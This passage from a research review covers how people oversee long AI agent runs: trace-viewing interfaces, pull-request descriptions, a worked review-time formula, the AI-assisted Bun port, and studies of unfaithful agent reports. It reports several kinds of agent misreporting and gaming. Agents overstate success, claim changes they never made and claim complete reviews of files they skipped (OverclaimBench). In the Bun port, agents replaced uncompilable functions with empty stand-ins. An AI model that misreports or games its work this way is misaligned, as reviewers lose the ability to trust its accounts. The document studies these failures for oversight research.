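Researchers have measured larger savings from rearranging the record of a run without condensing it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that visually separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and adds a timeline, a terminal view and file previews. Eight people used it to answer questions about runs in which an agent had trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. For comparison, they reviewed a different run with the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent.

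Participants averaged 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI, 38% less than the 145 seconds they averaged with the dashboard. With 14 or 15 questions per run, AgentGUI saved about 13 minutes. It saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how the agent had divided its time (59 seconds). Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

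The gain came from a better layout, not from summaries, since both interfaces contained the same categories of information. Participants were asked to find things in the record and were told where in the interface to look. Someone who reviews the date change has to work out what to look for. AgentGUI might quickly take her to step 112 if she already suspected that the agent had missed a place, but the study did not test whether AgentGUI would lead her to suspect that.

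Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, found a similar gain with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram. Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real coding sessions, five with VibeTrace and five with the same agent's ordinary terminal output. They took 44.0 seconds per question with 95% accuracy using the diagram, compared with 99.7 seconds and 76% using the terminal. Some questions asked where an error had occurred or what had caused it, which is closer to reviewing than finding a file. But every question came with a selected excerpt and a set of possible answers, which a reviewer of a complete run doesn't have.

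Yan and colleagues based VibeTrace on interviews with 12 experienced users, who doubted agent-written summaries because they described actions without evidence. VibeTrace therefore diagrams what the agent did instead of relying on its narrative. A summary can still complement the diagram. In one case from a later study of the tool, a user had asked an agent to compare two ways of building an interface and present the comparison as a web page. He opened three errors marked in red on the diagram, then read in a summary at the end of the run that the agent had lacked permission to write files, which connected the failures. This is a single case, chosen by Yan and colleagues to illustrate their own tool.

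All three teams tested interfaces they had designed, and in *AgentGUI* and *From Watching to Steering* they also wrote the questions. This favours questions that are easy to answer with the new interface, though it doesn't invalidate the results. Unlike a written summary, the two faster interfaces leave the record intact, so a reviewer who misreads one part of the display can check it against the rest.

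### Long research runs

The longest runs in these studies come from *Atlas* (Suh, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a workspace for scientists developed at the Allen Institute for AI. Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work. An agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average, reading papers, proposing hypotheses and running experiments, and produced an average of 170 items. Atlas showed each run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and branches for the directions the agent had pursued, postponed or rejected. It could also arrange the papers and findings in other ways, such as a table, timeline or graph.

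Every participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat and a file viewer. Both reviews had the same 20-minute limit, so the study could not measure time saved, only how the work felt. Median workload on a standard questionnaire, scored from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace. Participants also felt less rushed with Atlas. Their median rating of how well they understood the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and all 14 preferred Atlas for understanding those decisions.

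This is useful evidence about consequential decisions, because the chat log in the ordinary workspace had recorded the same postponed and rejected directions, and participants could also ask the agent there for a summary. They still had trouble finding the alternatives in a long narrative, but found them easily when the tree gave each one its own branch. Atlas also attaches a card to each step describing what the agent did and why, so the benefit comes from a mixture of navigation and condensed text, which the study did not test separately.

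Less effort does not necessarily mean a better or faster verdict. Suh and colleagues point out that their measures do not establish whether Atlas helps people verify results more accurately. Some participants found both workspaces equally helpful for judging whether a finding answered the research question or contradicted another finding, since they had to read the final documents either way. Three participants preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping track of where they were, and two of them said this was because they were still learning Atlas.

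Six participants later used Atlas in their own work for about a week. One understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then found in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the dataset. Reading only the summary would have been quicker, but it would have caused problems later if the researcher had built on a result that did not exist.

### Descriptions of pull requests

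Software teams have far more data on written accounts, but their records of pull requests give calendar time, not minutes of reading.

The earliest large study dates from before agents wrote most pull requests by themselves. In March 2023, developers began using Copilot for PRs, a GitHub tool that generated a description of a pull request from its code changes and could add a walkthrough. *Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (2024) compared 17,177 pull requests that used the tool with 50,695 that did not. It weighted the second group to resemble the first on 17 variables, including size, programming language and the author's experience. By this estimate, pull requests with generated descriptions closed 19.3 hours sooner on average, and their odds of being merged were 1.57 times as high.

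The average saving of 19.3 hours is weak evidence of how much reading time reviewers saved. The median request closed after 12.2 hours with a generated description and 16.1 hours without one, so an average saving larger than either figure must come largely from a minority of requests that stayed open for a long time. Some of the 17 characteristics, such as the number of comments, arise during the review. The description may have affected them, so adjusting for them can distort the estimate. Authors also chose whether to use the tool, and those who did may have differed in ways the data did not record.

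The generated text was also incomplete. In 311 requests whose authors had edited the description further, the additions included the purpose of the change (13%) and information about testing (9%). A diff seldom shows either. An agent that has done the work can report the purpose of the change and any testing, so a description from a current agent could help a reviewer more than these did. It could also contain claims that would not appear in a description based only on the diff.

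Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. OpenAI's Codex was the only one that often divided its descriptions with headings and lists. Its requests had the shortest median time from opening to closing or merging, at 0.02 hours, and the highest merge rate, at 83%. GitHub Copilot's requests had a median time of 13 hours and a merge rate of 43%. Watanabe and colleagues found that structured descriptions were associated with faster completion, but they make no causal claim and note that the structured requests may have contained simpler changes or better code.

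The comparison also covers only five agents, each with its own users and kinds of task, so it supports only limited conclusions about writing style. Cursor wrote mainly plain text and still had the second-shortest median, at 54 minutes. Few people can read a description, examine a diff and check one against the other in 0.02 hours (72 seconds), so many of these requests probably went through with little review or after a check elsewhere. Only 22% of all requests in the study received a comment from a reviewer.

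Google and Atlassian both advise developers that a good description speeds up review. According to *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026), nobody had tested the effect of descriptions on review empirically. The Copilot study did examine it, but did not establish cause and effect. A convincing test would assign descriptions at random and record how long reviewers spent reading.

The closest experiment tested generated code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a company's randomised trial, run in October and November 2024, of an AI system that wrote patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the changes. The team thought this was because reviewers felt responsible for checking the patch as well as the author's code. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches for reviewers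 and showed them only to authors. Generated descriptions could also slow reviewers who feel they have to check them, particularly if the descriptions are long. In the Copilot study, the median generated description had 1,825 characters, compared with 343 for the others.

### Which reviews the timings cover

Everyday reviews take much longer than those in these experiments, so there is more time to save. Before building Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used agents almost daily. Their runs lasted from five minutes to more than 19 hours, and they typically took between half an hour and more than two hours to make sense of one. If a two-hour review consisted entirely of looking things up, the 38% saving from AgentGUI would be about 45 minutes. Real reviews also involve judging the work and deciding what to do next, and the evidence of a time saving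 there is the 12 seconds per verdict in the third Magentic-UI study.

The comparison with a full trace may also overstate how much time people would save in practice, because few people read full traces. In the Atlas study, 13 of the 14 participants said they normally skimmed an agent's output for the important parts, and only two read it from beginning to end. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking. For people who already review this way, a good account might make the review longer, as the specification did in the second Magentic-UI study. The extra minutes could still be worthwhile if the account led them to an error they would have missed.

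The measured time savings therefore come from three kinds of short exercise: judging an agent's answer to a question it had researched on the web, looking up facts about a research run, and answering questions about an excerpt from a coding session. For runs of about an hour and a half, there is good evidence that a structured account makes the review feel easier, but no measurement of time saved. None of these experiments varied run length while keeping the task and interface the same. None timed reviewers deciding whether to approve a complete pull request like the date change, with and without the agent's report.

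## Whether review time stays flat as runs lengthen

Until an experiment varies run length, we can at least calculate what would have to be true for a reviewer to need the same time after 2,000 steps as after 200.

### A formula for one checkpoint

The formula below is this reference's own illustration. It comes from no study, and its numbers are round guesses. Let T be the reviewer's time at one checkpoint, in minutes:

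T = a + S(r + f·v)

Here a is the fixed time to regain context, S is the number of items in the account, r is the time to read one item, f is the share of items the reviewer checks against other evidence, and v is the time per check. Suppose the agent makes d consequential decisions per step, on average, over a run of n steps. If each item covers one decision, the number of decisions that the account leaves out is

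H = max(0, d·n − S)

If a = 3 minutes, r = 0.5, v = 4, f = 0.25 and d = 1/20, each item takes 0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5 minutes on average. A run of 200 steps contains 10 decisions, so a ten-item summary covers them all and takes 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18 minutes to review. A ten-item summary of a 2,000-step run also takes 18 minutes, but it leaves out 90 of the run's 100 decisions. A summary that lists all 100 takes 153 minutes.

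Missed errors matter as well as review time. Suppose one decision in 20 is wrong, and a check always exposes a wrong decision while reading alone never does. The last column of the table gives the expected number of wrong decisions the reviewer misses.

| Run and account | Review time | Decisions left out | Wrong decisions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps, ten-item summary | 18 min | 0 | 0.4 |
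| 2,000 steps, ten-item summary | 18 min | 90 | 4.9 |
| 2,000 steps, full list, a quarter checked | 153 min | 0 | 3.8 |
| 2,000 steps, full list, 92.5% checked | 423 min | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 steps, a checkpoint every 200 steps | 180 min in total | 0 | 3.8 in total |

Reviewing the full list takes a long time, and the reviewer still misses nearly four errors because she reads all 100 items but checks only 25. To miss no more than she would after a short run, she would have to check all but seven or eight items, which takes about seven hours. Stopping the agent every 200 steps keeps each checkpoint at 18 minutes, but the total review time still grows with the run. The total is 27 minutes longer than one long review because she has to regain context nine extra times, but she can correct a mistake before the agent builds on it.

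Several of the quantities held fixed would probably change in longer runs. Reviewers would likely need more time to regain context if they set the task days earlier. A reviewer facing 100 items may check a smaller share of them than one facing ten, which would make review of the full list quicker and less reliable than the table suggests.

Agents' own reports tend to contain fewer than ten items. In the 5,115 coding sessions that *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* analysed for omissions, the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. At one decision per 20 steps, a session of that length has about three decisions, which four claims could cover. At the same rate, a run of 2,000 steps would have about 100 decisions and need a much longer report.

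### What would keep the cost flat

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that consequential decisions keep occurring at a constant rate as a run lengthens. If the task fixes their number, one list of that many items is enough for a run of any length, and review time and the number of missed errors both stay flat. In the "Alex Turner" run, for example, only two actions had any effect outside the agent.

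The Atlas study gives a rough count for research tasks. In its 28 runs, Suh and colleagues found that the agent postponed an average of 22 options per run and ruled out six. One 90-minute run had 59 such options, so the number depends heavily on the question as well as the length. Reviewing 28 options at 1.5 minutes each would take about 45 minutes with the fixed time included, more than twice the 20 minutes participants had. Many of the options may not have mattered, though, and the runs were too similar in length to show whether the count levels off.

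Ranking an agent's decisions by importance would help if only a few matter and somebody can tell which. A summary could then list ten decisions and leave out the other 90 with little harm. But important decisions can look trivial. One researcher interviewed by Suh and colleagues discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another noticed that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because knowing the field made the result look suspicious. An agent ranking its own decisions might have left both off the list.

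Ranking also gets harder as the record grows. In tests by Sun, Yan and colleagues (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, 2026), three AI models found at least one relevant piece of evidence for a consequential decision in 67% of cases when the record was short and 42% when it was long. Even with perfect ranking, a ten-item summary can show at most ten of the 50 wrong decisions that a 20,000-step run would contain on the assumptions above.

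Grouping reduces S without dropping anything if the members of each group are so alike that checking one checks the rest. That isn't true of steps grouped only because they happened one after another. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that summarising sets of steps makes a trace less wordy but can hide errors in how the agent carried them out.

### Summaries of summaries

Grouping can continue over several levels, with a summary for each group of steps, then summaries of those summaries, up to a single page. This technique, recursive summarisation, became well known in 2021, when OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then combined the summaries until only one remained. A person could judge any one summary by comparing it with the passage or summaries it was made from, without reading the whole book.

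The running summaries that coding agents write, each built on the last, are a simpler version. *PRInTS* (2025), which trains a model to judge the steps of an agent searching for information, writes this as hₜ = LLM(q, hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, sₜ, aₜ). The new summary hₜ depends on the question q, the previous summary hₜ₋₁, the latest tool response oₜ₋₁ and the current step (sₜ, aₜ). Earlier steps enter only through the previous summary, so later summaries cannot restore an omitted detail unless the agent comes across it again.

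A tree keeps the lower levels, so the reviewer can open them for detail. Suppose a program arranges the 100 decisions of the 2,000-step run in ten groups of ten, each with a one-line heading. The reviewer needs 3 minutes to regain context and half a minute to read each heading, or 8 minutes in all. Reviewing the ten decisions in one group takes another 15 minutes, for a total of 23. She has then seen ten decisions, as many as in the flat summary, but she chose which ten. Reviewing every group brings the total to 158 minutes, slightly longer than the full list takes, because she also reads the headings.

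A run of 20,000 steps needs one more level of headings. Reaching and reviewing one group of ten decisions then takes 28 minutes, five more than before, but the run has 1,000 decisions instead of 100. A tree of headings therefore keeps the time to look up any one decision nearly flat, while the share of decisions the reviewer checks falls from 10% to 1%.

Opening one group checks only that group. The reviewer of the date change might open "Converted the database", find everything in order and learn nothing about "Updated every caller", where the agent missed the billing export. If one group in ten contains a serious error and the headings give no clue, she has a one-in-ten chance of opening the group with the error.

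She could treat what she opened as a sample, but a small sample is weak evidence. If five of the 100 decisions are wrong and she fully checks ten chosen at random, all ten will be right 58% of the time. Checking a single branch gives weaker evidence than a random sample, because its decisions tend to concern the same files and rest on the same assumptions. The branch where something looks wrong may not contain the cause either, since faults in the runs that Wang and colleagues traced usually entered long before their symptoms appeared.

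Suh and colleagues describe an imagined review that shows the value of checking a second branch. A researcher opens a finding that the agent rated as high-confidence and sees that the experiment behind it accepted only exact matches, which he thinks is too strict for the question. He then opens a neighbouring experiment that scored answers differently and found a smaller effect, and he decides that the size of the effect is still unsettled. If he had stopped at the first experiment, he would have doubted the finding without seeing a result that conflicted with it.

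Summaries can also lengthen the run they condense. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder 480B took 15% more turns when a model summarised its old steps than when it kept the full history. The extra turns may be mostly repeated attempts, which would add few decisions for the reviewer to check, but she still has a longer record to search.

### Diffs follow the net change

A diff avoids much of this problem because its length does not depend on the steps in between. If an agent writes and deletes 300 lines ten times, then keeps 40 lines, the diff shows 40 lines. For a deliverable of fixed size, reading the diff therefore takes the same time however long the run.

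Larger deliverables still produce larger diffs, and agents may take on larger tasks as they become able to work longer. Data on pull requests do not show such growth so far. According to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests changed slightly fewer lines on average than people's in every quarter studied, though the difference was too small to matter in practice. The time to merge agents' pull requests also stayed largely stable.

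Individual developers report larger increases. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a practitioner who went from committing a few hundred lines a week to committing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. Both accounts can be true if agents mainly increase the number of changes, not their size. Each pull request would then take about as long to read as before, and the burden would come from their number, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied.

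Evidence on whether reviewers keep up is mixed. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, median review duration rose by 441.5%, and merges without review rose by 31.3%. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Public projects may not resemble companies, and the count misses changes that a person submitted after an agent wrote much of the code. None of these sources links a pull request to the length of the run that produced it.

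### A port of a million lines

The clearest public example of a very long run with a very large diff is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator described the work in July 2026 in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and up to 64 AI agents worked on the conversion at once. It took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

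The port shows that a final diff can leave out much of the work behind it. Sumner's published hourly figures add up to about 1.04 million added lines in the first two days of commits. The diff that the team merged after nine more days of work added 1,009,272 lines, slightly fewer than those two days alone. The agents made 6,502 commits, and much of the later work rewrote or replaced earlier code. The diff was still far too long for one person to read in those 11 days. At 1,000 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, it would take about 1,000 hours, nearly four times the 264 hours in that period.

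Sumner made most of the important decisions before the agents began translating. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then wrote a table of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read over both documents and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. This made S small in the formula, because a person could read the rules and each rule governed thousands of translated lines.

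Claude agents also reviewed every change. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others received only the diff and instructions to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner says he reviewed the pull request by checking whether these agents caught discrepancies and enforced the guides, and by reading "a lot of the code" next to the original, though he doesn't say how much. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the instructions instead of individual lines. For example, when he asked for every package to compile, agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

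Tests replaced reading for the rest of the code. Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, so the same tests could run against both versions. On Linux, the suite included 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests were running and not being skipped. He reports that nobody deleted or disabled a test.

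The port still introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team had fixed by the time he wrote. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig ran one line in every build, while Rust dropped the nearly identical line from release builds, which broke live reloading for some projects. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have approved them.

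One fault came from a placeholder that an agent had documented in the code. In the port, the agent entered 64 instead of the original 2,048 for a value that determines how many file names Bun can store. A comment, among a million other lines in the diff, described the 64 as a "nonzero stand-in" until a later phase. The placeholder was not replaced in that phase, so the limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and large projects reached it.

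A port suits this kind of review better than most tasks because the old program defines what the new one should do. In the newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely adds that this also requires an engineer who knows the code very well and a test suite strong enough that passing it means the program works. The port reached users through Claude Code, which Sumner says had used it since June. The programmer Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number that Bun's developers had not yet released.

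The date change has no older program that handles UTC correctly, and nobody has written a test for midnight. Tests replace reading only for the behaviour they cover, and somebody has to check the tests. Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman without formal software training who ran a healthcare platform that agents had built. She could try out the screens herself, but had to rely on automated checks for backups and audits. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure, and another report left out checks that had returned no result when it calculated its pass rate. She began recreating known failures to see whether the tests caught them. This work grows with the number of tests rather than the number of steps, so it could stay manageable in a long run, but it still takes time.

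### Run length and review time in researchers' own estimates

No published study appears to have plotted human review time against run length, with and without summaries. The closest data come from Suh and colleagues, who interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers before designing Atlas. Each interviewee estimated how long their runs typically lasted and how long it took to make sense of one. The table groups the interviewees by the longest run in their typical range.

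| Longest typical run | People | Time to make sense of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 | 30 minutes to 1 hour |
| 4 hours | 5 | 1 to 2 hours (three people), 1 to 3 hours (one), 30 minutes to 1 hour (one) |
| 8 hours | 4 | 1 to 2 hours (two people), 30 minutes to 2 hours (one), 2 hours or more (one) |
| More than 19 hours | 2 | 2 hours or more (both) |

Review time rises with run length in these estimates, but much more slowly. The longest runs are almost 40 times as long as the shortest and take at least twice as long to understand. The exact increase is unclear because "2 hours or more" has no upper limit. The person with the shortest runs spends at least as long reviewing as the agent spends on the task.

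Review time may grow slowly because the researchers read a smaller share of a long run, which would leave more decisions unseen. Seven of the 14 people in the later Atlas study said that their agents produced too much to review completely. The 12 people also work in different fields on different tasks, and nobody counted the errors they missed, so their answers cover review time but not accuracy.

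### An experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would have to vary run length and the type of account separately. Researchers could collect runs of 200, 600 and 2,000 steps and give each reviewer the diff and one of four accounts of the run: the plain trajectory, a ten-item summary, a full list of decisions, or an expandable tree. Random assignment would keep better reviewers or easier tasks from favouring one account, and no reviewer should see the same task twice.

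The experiment should separate two reasons that runs get long. In one set of runs, the agent would produce the same change every time but make more failed attempts in the longer runs. In the other, the change would grow with the length of the run. If the agent's account is good, review time should increase little with length in the first set. The second set would show how review time changes when longer runs produce larger changes.

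The researchers also need to know the right answers, so they could plant errors as Sun and colleagues did to test AI reviewers, by replacing a documented behaviour with a different one that still passes the existing tests. Some runs should have no errors, so that a reviewer who rejects everything does not score well. The others should all have the same ratio of errors to consequential decisions, with some errors near the beginning. The researchers would record the time to a verdict, the errors found, the false alarms and the reviewer's confidence. A log of which items reviewers opened would give direct estimates of f and v, and asking reviewers to set the tasks two days before the review would give a realistic value for a.

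A study of whether review time stays flat as runs lengthen would need to avoid time limits. Earlier studies used limits of five and 20 minutes, which make review time look flat whether or not it is. The study would also need far more people than the dozen or so in those experiments. It would take about 90 reviewers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two kinds of account, with each reviewer using both.

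The formula predicts that with the ten-item summary, review time will stay flat but missed errors will rise with the number of decisions. With the full list, it predicts that review time will rise, and so will missed errors if reviewers check the same share of items. The results would count as flat only if both time and missed errors stayed within a margin the researchers set in advance, such as 10% more of each for a run ten times as long. A tree or ranked summary that met this standard in the second set, where the change grows with the run, would be much stronger evidence than one that met it only when the agent failed more often.

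## Omissions and false claims in agents' reports

Agents' accounts contain false claims and omissions, although the calculations for a single checkpoint assumed that whatever appears in an account is true. Researchers published three measurements of these errors in 2026, with headline rates of 1.7% for pull-request descriptions, 37% for work reports from real coding sessions, and about 55% for file reviews in a purpose-built test. The rates differ so much mainly because each team counted something different.

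### Descriptions that do not match the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code changes in 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents. They could not read that many by hand, so a program gave each request a score between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3·s₁ + 0.4·s₂ + 0.3·s₃

The first part, s₁, measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of code changed. The second, s₂, measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files the agent changed. The third, s₃, measures whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix or a new feature. s₂ carries the most weight because file types are the easiest to verify. 406 requests (1.7%) scored below 0.61, which counted as a clear mismatch.

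The score does not measure whether a statement matches what the code does. In the date change, the program could not detect that 14 places use dates, so the claim "updated every caller" would pass. An accurate claim that "all tests pass" might lower the score if the agent had changed no test files.

Two researchers checked the score by classifying 600 requests themselves. About 74% of the requests that the score flagged were clear mismatches (its precision), and it flagged about 55% of the clear mismatches in the sample (its recall). Correcting the 406 flagged requests for both gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548, or about 550 requests, which is 2.4% of the total. This estimate may still be too low because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores. The sample therefore probably contained too few of the ordinary, high-scoring requests in which the score can miss a mismatch, which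 would inflate the measured recall.

The team sorted 432 requests with a partial or complete mismatch into eight types. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text. The 432 came from 974 requests that people had read, 374 of which the score had already flagged, so types that the score detects well are overrepresented. GitHub Copilot had clear mismatches in 8.7% of its requests, compared with 0.4% for Devin, and 74.0% of Copilot's classified mismatches were claims of changes it had not made.

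Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the clearly mismatched requests and 80.0% of the others. The accepted mismatched requests took 55.8 hours to merge on average, against 16.0 hours for the others. Both associations remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They don't claim that a bad description causes rejection, and many of the rejections may have another explanation. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and maintainers merged only eight of those 234. Without Copilot, the gap in acceptance rates is much smaller, at about 62% against 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests that some of these requests were unfinished and would have been rejected even with an accurate description. Mismatched requests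 also received slightly fewer reviews and comments than the rest, so the longer wait is not evidence that reviewers worked harder on them.

### Claims that the run does not support

A diff cannot show whether an agent ran the tests or whether a fix works. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, therefore compared agents' reports with their trajectories. They used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions whose developers had agreed to publish the logs. From 500 randomly chosen sessions, they took one report from each session that had one and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher checked the claims against everything recorded before the report, and another verified the result. They did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because it was untested.

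Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162 reports, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more, so a reviewer who finds one false claim should expect to find another. The unfaithful claims were concentrated in particular reports. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from these reports, and its published error rates imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful. Reports made about six claims on average, so if the unfaithful ones had been spread at random, nearly three quarters of the reports would have had at least one.

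To learn what kinds of false claims agents make, the team used a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The table shows the four categories of these claims. The shares add up to more than 100% because a few claims fit more than one.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent updated one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the same page still worked the old way |
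| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a loss of sound without isolating it from the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request that the team had merged an hour before the fix existed |

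In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables when the server started, and assured the user that they would now exist before two background programs tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine its code relied on and found that the routine discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The diff showed the edit, but nothing in the run had shown that the new code created any tables.

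Yang and colleagues found 56 claims like this, in which the agent treated a finished step or a narrow check as proof of a wider result. In another session, a rebuilt plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test that used a stand-in for the real program, and the agent told the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung the next time the user tried it. A third agent cut a code checker's output down to a line with the number of files checked, 236, and the fixes applied, none, then reported "All clean". The line showed only that the checker had run, and later checks found a formatting error. Each agent had done real work, so a reviewer who asked for some evidence of work would have been satisfied.

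All 339 claims come from errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Unnoticed errors may be of different kinds, so the shares in the table may not hold for false claims overall.

Yang and colleagues also measured the further work that followed in 286 cases where a user challenged a claim. Users wrote an average of 4.3 more messages (median three), and agents spent an average of 12.71 minutes responding and running commands (median 5.57). In one case in ten, this took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking between the agent's answer and the next message. But the figures also include work that the task needed anyway. One agent had pushed its changes to the wrong copy of a project and reported "Done", and much of the follow-up was spent getting them into the right one, which would have been necessary even after an accurate report, though it might have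 happened sooner.

Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions. Failing software annoys people even when the agent describes it accurately, so the false claims may account for only part of the difference.

### Reviews that skipped files

In real sessions, researchers have to judge each claim separately because every task is different. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which a program can check the main claim. An agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief that includes how it scoped the review. The five versions of the task are a security audit of a billing service, a review of infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning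 brief from a software team's backlog. They have between 100 and 519 files to read. Every task is feasible, unlike in earlier experiments that broke the agents' tools or removed files they needed.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. For every file, a program listed the lines that appear in no other file. A file counted as read if any tool call's output contained one of those lines, so a keyword search that returned one such line from a long document was enough. Even by this lenient test, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of the runs. They saw every line of every file in only 19.3% of runs. Among runs that passed the lenient test, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

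A language model then compared each final report with the list of unread files and sorted the runs as follows.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent read something from every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| It skipped files and admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| It skipped files and did not disclose the gap | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

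Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. Across models, the share of incomplete runs with a misleading outcome ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted between one and four defects in each set of files, such as a payments program that stored full card numbers. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects when they had read something from every file, 58.2% when they had falsely claimed to have done so, and 42.0% when they had skipped files without disclosing it. They missed the most, 76.8%, when they admitted skipping files, but a reader would at least know that somebody still had to look at the remaining files.

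The ratio of 1.8 is only approximate because these comparisons pool tasks of different difficulty, and the incomplete reviews were not spread evenly among them. The link between what agents read and what they found is much clearer. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had read all the lines needed to recognise it, and 1.8% if they had not.

Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The 55% rate therefore applies to long, tedious reviews with evidence scattered over many files. The rate would probably be much lower for a request to fix one function.

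### Why the three rates do not conflict

| Study | Unit | Task | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | One pull-request description | Code changes of any size | A low score when a program compares the description with the diff | 1.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | One work report | Whatever developers asked for in real sessions | At least one claim that the record contradicts or does not support | 37.24% |
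| Smyth and colleagues | One review run | Reading 100 to 519 files | An unread file, with a false claim of completeness or no disclosure | about 55% |

The same report could pass one of these tests and fail another. The description of the date change would probably pass the first because its wording fits the task and the files, but it would fail the second because the agent's search at step 112 contradicts the claim "updated every caller". OverclaimBench checks only what the agent read, so an agent that opened every file and misjudged all of them would pass.

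The unit of counting affects the rate, because a report with six claims has six chances to contain a false one. The rate also depends on what counts as a mismatch. Gong and colleagues counted only clear mismatches towards their 1.7%. When people read the descriptions and included partial mismatches, they found mismatches in 432 of 974, though that sample contained unusually many suspicious pull requests. The studies also cover different agents, since Gong's paper appeared in January 2026 and several of the models in OverclaimBench came out that summer.

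Of the three figures, 37% is the most relevant to a reviewer of ordinary coding work, because it comes from real tasks and from a reading of the whole record. But it describes 435 reports from developers who chose to publish their sessions, and Yang and colleagues don't present it as an estimate for all sessions, let alone for those at companies with private code.

### Counting what an agent leaves out

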